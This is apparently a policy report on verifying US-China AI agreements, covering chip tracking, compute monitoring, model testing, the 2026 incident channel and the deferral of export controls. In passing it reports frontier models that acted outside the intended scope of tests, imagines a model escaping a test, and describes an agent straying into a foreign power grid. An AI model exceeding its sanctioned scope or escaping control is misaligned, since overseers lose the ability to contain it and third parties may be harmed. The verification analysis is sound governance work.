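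The location and ownership of chips are harder to check. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. New chips would be easier to track because few companies are involved in making them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory.

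A chip could report its own position. In the usual design, it replies to a coded message from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away it can be. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. That is enough to distinguish Texas from Shenzhen, but it might not distinguish Shenzhen from a country bordering China.

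Measuring how much computing a developer uses, and for what, requires access to the site. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that developers keep records of a training run so that an inspector can rerun parts of it and compare the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) combines several layers of checks, so that a cheat who defeats one can still be caught by another. These include checks on the chips, checks outside them, such as network taps and sensors that estimate computing from physical signals, and checks that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes.

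Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows that other proposals overlap heavily. Wasil and colleagues (2024) stay close to traditional arms control, with inspectors, satellites, financial intelligence and a register of chip locations. Harack and colleagues (2025) and Scher and Thiergart (2025) add devices on or near the chips, and the latter describe up to a hundred separate measures.

If none of these gives enough confidence, Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to cut the power to a site, since inspectors can confirm that the chips are off without learning what they were doing. This is awkward for governments worried about their lead, because a pause in training, which would slow them the most, is one of the easier measures to verify, while pre-release testing, which would slow them very little, is much harder.

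To confirm that a model passed its tests, an inspector would need to know that the company released the tested version and hadn't trained it on the answers. The United States has an advantage in testing its rival's models. Its testers have examined DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot models without permission because the weights are public, whereas Chinese testers can't download the leading American models. But American testers see the Chinese models only after release, when it is too late to withdraw them, and Chinese companies could stop publishing their weights.

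How people use a model is the hardest thing to check, because the same copy can repair software or attack it. Coe and Vaynman anticipated this problem when they wrote that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, because ships are large and look unlike anything civilian.

Research is almost as difficult to monitor, but an agreement that limits only chips would weaken as algorithms improve. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance frontier AI, so a monitor might watch both the computing power and the people. If AI systems take over much of the research, watching the people will reveal less.

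### How ready are the methods?

Satellites and inspectors already exist, but most of the technical devices don't yet exist in a form a treaty could rely on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, hardware-enabled enforcement and privacy-preserving verification "do not yet exist at governance grade". These methods would do the most to ease the conflict between transparency and security, since they could confirm compliance without showing an inspector everything else.

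Koopmanschap and Barten expect that constant monitoring, with shutdown as a fallback, would be enough to prevent violations involving chips that inspectors already know about. They are much less confident about finding hidden chips.

Few good estimates of verification costs exist. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, though they expect enforcement to get more expensive as limits fall and more organisations become able to break them. Coe and Vaynman's view that inspectors cost little compared with an arms race may well hold for AI too, given what companies spend on chips. But it doesn't cover the commercial cost of exposing trade secrets or interrupting work, which could be far larger than the inspectors' salaries.

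Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. An American agency could watch every American data centre and still have no way to convince Beijing that its reports were true. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI so highly for competition. These objections apply more to an ambitious treaty than to small promises that each side can check on its own.

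### Can anyone check the promises of 2026?

The incident channel has no public definition of an incident, so there is no violation to detect. If China said nothing after one of its models escaped from a test, the United States could not show that China had broken its word.

Even with a clear definition, a country would probably notice an intrusion into its own hospitals or power stations but not an accident inside a foreign laboratory. Both American and Chinese laboratories have had such accidents. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot among those that acted outside the intended scope of tests in 2026.

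The channel can still be useful, because a state whose agent has strayed into the other's power grid has its own reason to call and explain that it was an accident. However, Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. An attacker could make the same call. Records of what the agent did would be more convincing, but they could also reveal how the model works. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to develop a habit of talking before a crisis, which might at least help officials recognise an unusual message.

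The principle on military AI is harder to verify. Udinmwen notes that neither government has defined "major military actions" or said how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent's wording also differs from Xi's, so the two governments may not have agreed on a text.

A drone looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its target. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is only formally involved in the decision. An inspector would have to examine the rival's targeting software and records to learn more, and any military would be very reluctant to show them. If the chance of detection were 2 per cent and the gain from undetected cheating were 10, the penalty would have to exceed 490 to deter it.

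Both countries may keep the promise anyway, since neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. But then the United States would get the benefit without conceding anything. It would have little reason to hold back a chip rule or a testing requirement in exchange for either promise.

### Measures that verification needs

Some deferred measures are verification tools, so putting them off can make a later deal harder to check. Chip tracking is the clearest example. If governments track every new chip from the factory, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins. Each chip that goes untracked before then adds to that search. If the reported figure of $7.5 billion in shipments through Megaspeed is right, the shipments contained 150,000 chips even at an assumed $50,000 each, enough for 15 sites of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

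The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect such diversion. It would also require chipmakers to share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It is not yet law, and Congress still has to pass the defence bill, though it has done so every year for half a century.

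The committee's version of the bill gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so it might not apply until the end of 2027. Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which would let a smuggler move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and Commerce could address it by choosing location signals or surprise visits.

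Industry opposition, more than fear of upsetting China, seems to explain the slow progress. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. On 30 November it announced it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits. After that announcement, the claim that tracking is infeasible is hard to defend, at least for customers who cooperate.

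The Senate passed a separate bill in May that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines from successful smuggling cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Informants matter most for finding small hidden sites, which satellites miss.

Domestic testing and incident reporting would help in a similar way. The incident channel depends on such reporting, and officials can't compare test standards with China while the administration keeps its own framework confidential. Governments that run these schemes at home learn which reports are useful and which tests developers can game, and they would need that knowledge to write an agreement.

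None of these measures amounts to mutual verification. The Chip Security Act would help the US government locate exported chips, but it would give China no information about chips in American data centres. It could also increase Chinese suspicion. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking functions and backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having built. If the Chinese government sees location checks as espionage, it may push its companies to use domestic chips, which American tracking requirements cannot cover.

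Some security measures may reduce what outsiders can see. When Chinese developers rent chips in overseas data centres, the owners can record who used how much computing power, and friendly governments can ask for those records. The November rule blocks much of this renting. It may slow Chinese developers, but it also encourages them to move their work to sites inside China, where American officials would need satellites, spies or Beijing's permission to learn about it.

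## How can a particular deferral be judged?

A government that defers a measure for the sake of a deal accepts some harm now for a chance to prevent more harm later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the delay improves the chance of a deal, how likely the rival is to keep it, and how long the delay lasts. By that standard, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule is easier to defend than the delay over Megaspeed, because American officials could name what they got in return and had set an end date.

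### A break-even test

The test below is this report's own construction. A deferral made for a deal is worthwhile if

*r* × *k* × *A* > *h* × *m*.

Here *r* is how much the delay raises the chance of a deal, *k* is the chance that the rival keeps the deal, and *A* is the harm that a kept deal would avert. On the other side, *h* is the harm done each month without the measure, and *m* is the number of months.

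Suppose that waiting raises the chance of a deal by 5 percentage points, that the rival is 50 per cent likely to comply, and that compliance would avert 200 units of harm. Waiting then averts an expected 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5 units of harm. If going without the measure does 1 unit of harm a month, a delay of up to five months is worthwhile. If the rival is only 10 per cent likely to comply, the limit falls to one month. The table gives the longest worthwhile delay, in months, for other values of *r* and *k*.

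| Rise in the chance of a deal | 10% likely to comply | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 5 points | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 20 points | 4 | 20 | 36 |

Negotiators can easily overestimate *r*. A negotiator who thinks a deal is 60 per cent likely may credit the delay with all 60 points, but if the deal would have been 55 per cent likely without the delay, the delay adds only 5. A delay can even make a deal less likely, since a rival that gets restraint without giving anything in return has less reason to make concessions for it. In that case *r* is negative and no delay is worthwhile.

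Doubling every harm doesn't change the answer. In the first example, the delay would be worth 10 units and would do 2 units of harm a month, so the limit would still be five months. An official therefore can't justify waiting just by pointing out how dangerous AI is, because the danger raises the value of the deferred measure as well as the value of the delay.

Higher stakes do matter if they affect one side of the comparison more than the other. If the deal would avert twice as much harm and the measure would do no more than before, the government could wait ten months instead of five. If models become more dangerous during the delay, it should wait less time. If the monthly harm starts at 1 unit and grows by 10 per cent a month, the total reaches the original five units after a little over four months.

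The formula leaves out several things that could change the result. It counts harm only until the government adopts the measure, but chips that have reached a rival stay there. It also omits precedent. A rival that wins one delay by threatening to walk out may threaten again, so a two-month delay could lead to more than two months of harm.

Allies may also react. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China partly at American request, and they have less reason to continue if the United States gives up its own controls in a deal. Finally, a total of benefits and harms doesn't show who bears the risk. A president gets the credit for a friendly summit, but the risk can fall on people who get none of the benefit, such as patients at a hospital that hackers shut down.

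### Applying the test to three cases

Nobody has reliable values for any of these quantities in a real case, but the test is still useful for working out what someone defending a delay would have to show.

Trump was not seeking a deal when he postponed the order on testing frontier models, so *r* was zero and the postponement fails the test however small the harm. A defence would have to show instead that 12 days without the order protected the American lead by enough to outweigh the loss of 12 days' preparation for testing. This is hard to believe, because the tests were voluntary and developers could have kept training during them. But the harm from such a short delay was probably small too. The cut in the testing period weakened the measure rather than delaying it, so the test for deferrals does not cover it.

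In the Megaspeed case, Trump did not name anything China would do in return. According to Hindustan Times, he described the dispute between his two cabinet secretaries as one between a man who "wants to be friendly with China" and one who "wants to have a blow-up". His description covers their attitudes and includes no estimate of how likely a blow-up was.

There is some evidence that the deferred measures were not very likely to end the truce between Washington and Beijing. *China accuses US of ignoring Trump, Xi rapport and targeting Chinese firms* (Seth, 2026) reports that Beijing protested in July 2026 after Washington blacklisted more than 60 Chinese companies. The two governments still extended their truce that September. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was still making no additions to its own Entity List.

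The monthly harm may also have been smaller than Megaspeed's earlier purchases suggest. An October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office says that the company stopped ordering from Nvidia after Malaysian and Singaporean officials began cracking down on smuggling that summer. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) relays a government statement that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. A listing that autumn might therefore have blocked few direct purchases, though it could have deterred resellers. And no authority has found that Megaspeed broke the rules, as Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China’s access* notes.

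Experts disagree even about how much the eventual listing will do. Tom's Hardware reports Chris McGuire's claim that the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia processors, because Commerce left out a designation that covers chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware disagrees, because a separate worldwide rule already covers such chips and, under the listing, officials will presume against granting a licence.

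So the gain from the delay is unproven and the harm is uncertain. The clearest fault is that Commerce gave no sign of when it would stop waiting. If the delay does harm every month, the total harm will eventually outweigh any fixed gain.

The deferral of the Affiliates Rule does better. China suspended its rare-earth controls in exchange, and the United States could check that it had, so *r* and *k* were both fairly high. But the deal averted a shortage of minerals, not an AI accident. A government may reasonably count that benefit if it admits it is trading security for supplies. Whether the exchange was worth a fourteen-month deferral depends on how much technology the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies bought in that time, and no public estimate exists.

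### Setting an end date

A deferral with a fixed expiry date ends unless officials extend it, while an open-ended one continues until they act. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the Affiliates Rule's requirements will return after 10 January 2027 unless Commerce's export bureau intervenes again. China also uses fixed expiry dates. Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026) reports that China extended its suspension of penalties on two groups of American organisations, one of 16 and one of 11, by two months from 10 November.

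The weakness is that a government can keep moving the date. Bessent announced the truce's extension in late September, but the bureau didn't publish its extension of the suspension until 9 November, the day the suspension was due to end. In the meantime, companies had to guess whether the rule would return, according to National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). Another of its articles, *BIS's 50% Rule*, warns that the start date may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy.

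An expiry date works better if each extension requires a new justification. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) found that the bureau had given no substantive reason for the latest extension. Even without a justification, a short extension is better than a long one because the next decision comes sooner.

### Making a measure conditional on the rival

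Climate policy provides a well-known example of refusing to act until others do. In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on greenhouse gases, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. *S. Res. 98* (1997) advised against signing any agreement that set new limits for developed countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

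The condition did not change China's position. Byrd told the Senate in January 1998 that China had answered with an unambiguous "no", according to the Congressional Record (1998). Developing countries argued that they shouldn't have to give up growth because of a problem they had not caused, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2017). American negotiators had agreed in Kyoto to cut emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level, but President Bill Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify the treaty. His successor, George W. Bush, rejected it in the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators* (2001), citing the 95–0 vote and the exemption of China and India.

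Supporters think the resolution worked. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* argued that any later treaty that violated it should fail too. Hagel argued in a 2001 speech in the Congressional Record that a treaty exempting some of the largest emitters could not be effective. He was right that China's emissions mattered, since they overtook those of the United States in about 2006. But if the resolution was meant to get China to accept limits, its condition had been failing for years by then, and the United States had no binding target either.

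A state that sets a condition has little leverage to get it met if it stops negotiating. In August 2001, Byrd still wanted developing countries to accept binding limits, but he was disappointed that Bush had left the talks. He pointed out in *U.S. Participation in Global Climate Change Response* that 178 countries had just reached an agreement without the United States, and that no other country could raise the question of developing countries with any chance of success.

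According to Biniaz, in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, the nonbinding resolution influenced the climate policies of Clinton, Bush and Barack Obama but apparently played no part in the later debate over whether to stay in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Under that agreement, the United States and China each set their own targets.

Byrd's reasoning is also weaker for many AI measures than it was for emissions. He accepted that waiting for scientists to be certain about global warming might leave it too late to act, and he compared early measures to insurance. But he thought it would "do no good for the United States to take such steps alone", because a greenhouse gas has the same effect wherever a factory releases it. Testing an American model before release protects Americans even if China tests nothing. His reasoning fits a pause in training better, since a rival could use the pause to catch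 up.

A government can also reverse the condition by adopting the measure now and suspending it if the rival does not match it. Kennedy did this in 1963 when he stopped atmospheric nuclear tests for as long as other states did the same. The European Union combined the two approaches in 2007. Its leaders promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 regardless of what others did, and by 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable commitments. They never adopted the higher target.

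The United States could limit the computing power its AI developers use in a training run, and end the limit after six months if China had not adopted one by then. The United States would risk at most six months of slower progress. It would be hard to decide whether China had complied, particularly because companies that dislike the limit would want the answer to be no. Making a measure depend on China in this way makes little sense for incident reporting, which is useful at home whatever China does.

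### Capability triggers and private notice

A government that thinks a measure is premature can commit to adopting it when models reach a specified capability. The June executive order already partly works this way, because its testing scheme covers only models whose cyber capabilities the NSA considers advanced enough. A law could require outside audits once any model, American or Chinese, completed a set of simulated attacks without human help. People who think such a model is far off would have little reason to object, since the requirement would cost developers almost nothing until one existed.

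Triggers also let countries accept the same duty at different times. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which the United States ratified, gave developing countries an extra ten years to cut chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave states a reason to join. Byrd suggested something similar for greenhouse gases in a December 1997 letter to Clinton. He wrote that developing countries could phase in limits according to their ability and growth, though he wanted them to start in the same period as everyone else.

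A trigger can come too late. Capabilities may jump between tests, or a developer may keep a model in-house long after it has crossed the threshold. Legislators should therefore set the threshold well below the level they fear. They should also write the duty into law in advance, or officials will be able to defer it when a model crosses the threshold.

If officials mainly fear surprising a rival, they can tell it privately what is coming and why. According to press reports at the time, the Biden administration warned Beijing before it tightened its chip controls in October 2023. The controls still went ahead, and the two governments agreed to AI talks a month later, though one case can't show that the warning helped. But notice also gives buyers time to stockpile chips and the rival time to threaten retaliation. Private notice is safest for rules on a government's own developers, because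 those rules give foreign companies nothing to stockpile.

### Who should decide?

Commerce could hold up Megaspeed's listing for months because it controls publication and faced no deadline. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed the MEGA Act to change this for Megaspeed alone. Freedom Bunker reports that the bill would have restricted sales to the company immediately and given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list it. The immediate restriction is more useful than the deadline because it would have removed the advantage of stalling.

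Congress could apply the idea more widely. A listing that the interagency committee had approved could take effect after 30 days unless the president signed an order delaying it and stating a reason and an end date. The president is better placed than one department to weigh diplomacy against security, and voters would know whom to hold responsible. This process would create a record that others could examine, but it would not guarantee better decisions, since Trump himself postponed the testing order.

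It would also reduce the influence of officials with other interests in the result. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in a letter to Lutnick that the government's 25 per cent fee on some chip sales to China creates "a perverse financial incentive" to approve them. According to Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*, she also raised a reported $1.2 billion stake in Nvidia that Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm Lutnick's sons now run, held when Trump nominated him. The fee and the stake don't prove that money caused the delay, but each is a reason not to leave the decision to Commerce alone.

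### What should legislatures and the public know?

Negotiators have good reasons for secrecy. A rival that knows which measures are on hold and how much officials fear its reaction can tell where to apply pressure. Trump's public remark about a "blow-up" may have encouraged Beijing to threaten one next time. Companies that learn they are about to be blacklisted can also stockpile chips or change owners.

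But secrecy can hide a poor reason as easily as a good one, and it may increase the harm. In June 2026, Commerce was holding back approved listings of companies. A source in Republic World's *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms* said that listing the lesser-known companies was especially important, because American suppliers may not know what those customers do. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, took the lack of published listings as proof that trade policy was "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". He may be right, but he had to infer this from what Commerce had not published.

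The Affiliates Rule was much more open, since anyone could read the suspension and its end date, but the public had little say. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that export-control law exempts such decisions from the usual duty to invite comments. The bureau had received comments on the original rule but did not consider them before extending the suspension.

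Legislators can learn more than the public without sitting in on every decision. After the Byrd-Hagel vote, the Senate set up a group to monitor the climate talks, and six senators, including Hagel and John Kerry, spent time with the American delegation in Kyoto. The resolution also asked for a detailed analysis of what any treaty would cost. The following January, Byrd complained that the administration had still not produced one. Asking for an analysis is therefore not enough unless the government must have it before it can proceed.

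Within days of deferring a measure, the government could send the leaders of the relevant committees a confidential notice stating which measure is on hold, what it hopes to get from the rival and when it will stop waiting. Officials would not need to put numbers on their hopes. One reason to keep the group small is that legislators might leak the notice or force the measure through to look tough. Commerce could also tell the public how many approved listings it was holding back and how long the oldest had waited, without naming a company. The government could publish its reasons once the talks ended.

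Congress instead had to start asking questions after the event. Singh's *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens* reports that members of both parties wanted Lutnick to explain the Megaspeed delay, and that senior Democrats told his department to keep its documents. On 4 December, Cantwell asked two Senate committees to question Lutnick at a joint public hearing on 17 December, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026). If the hearing takes place, senators could ask what he expected China to do in return for the delay, and when he would have ended it without the scandal at Nvidia.
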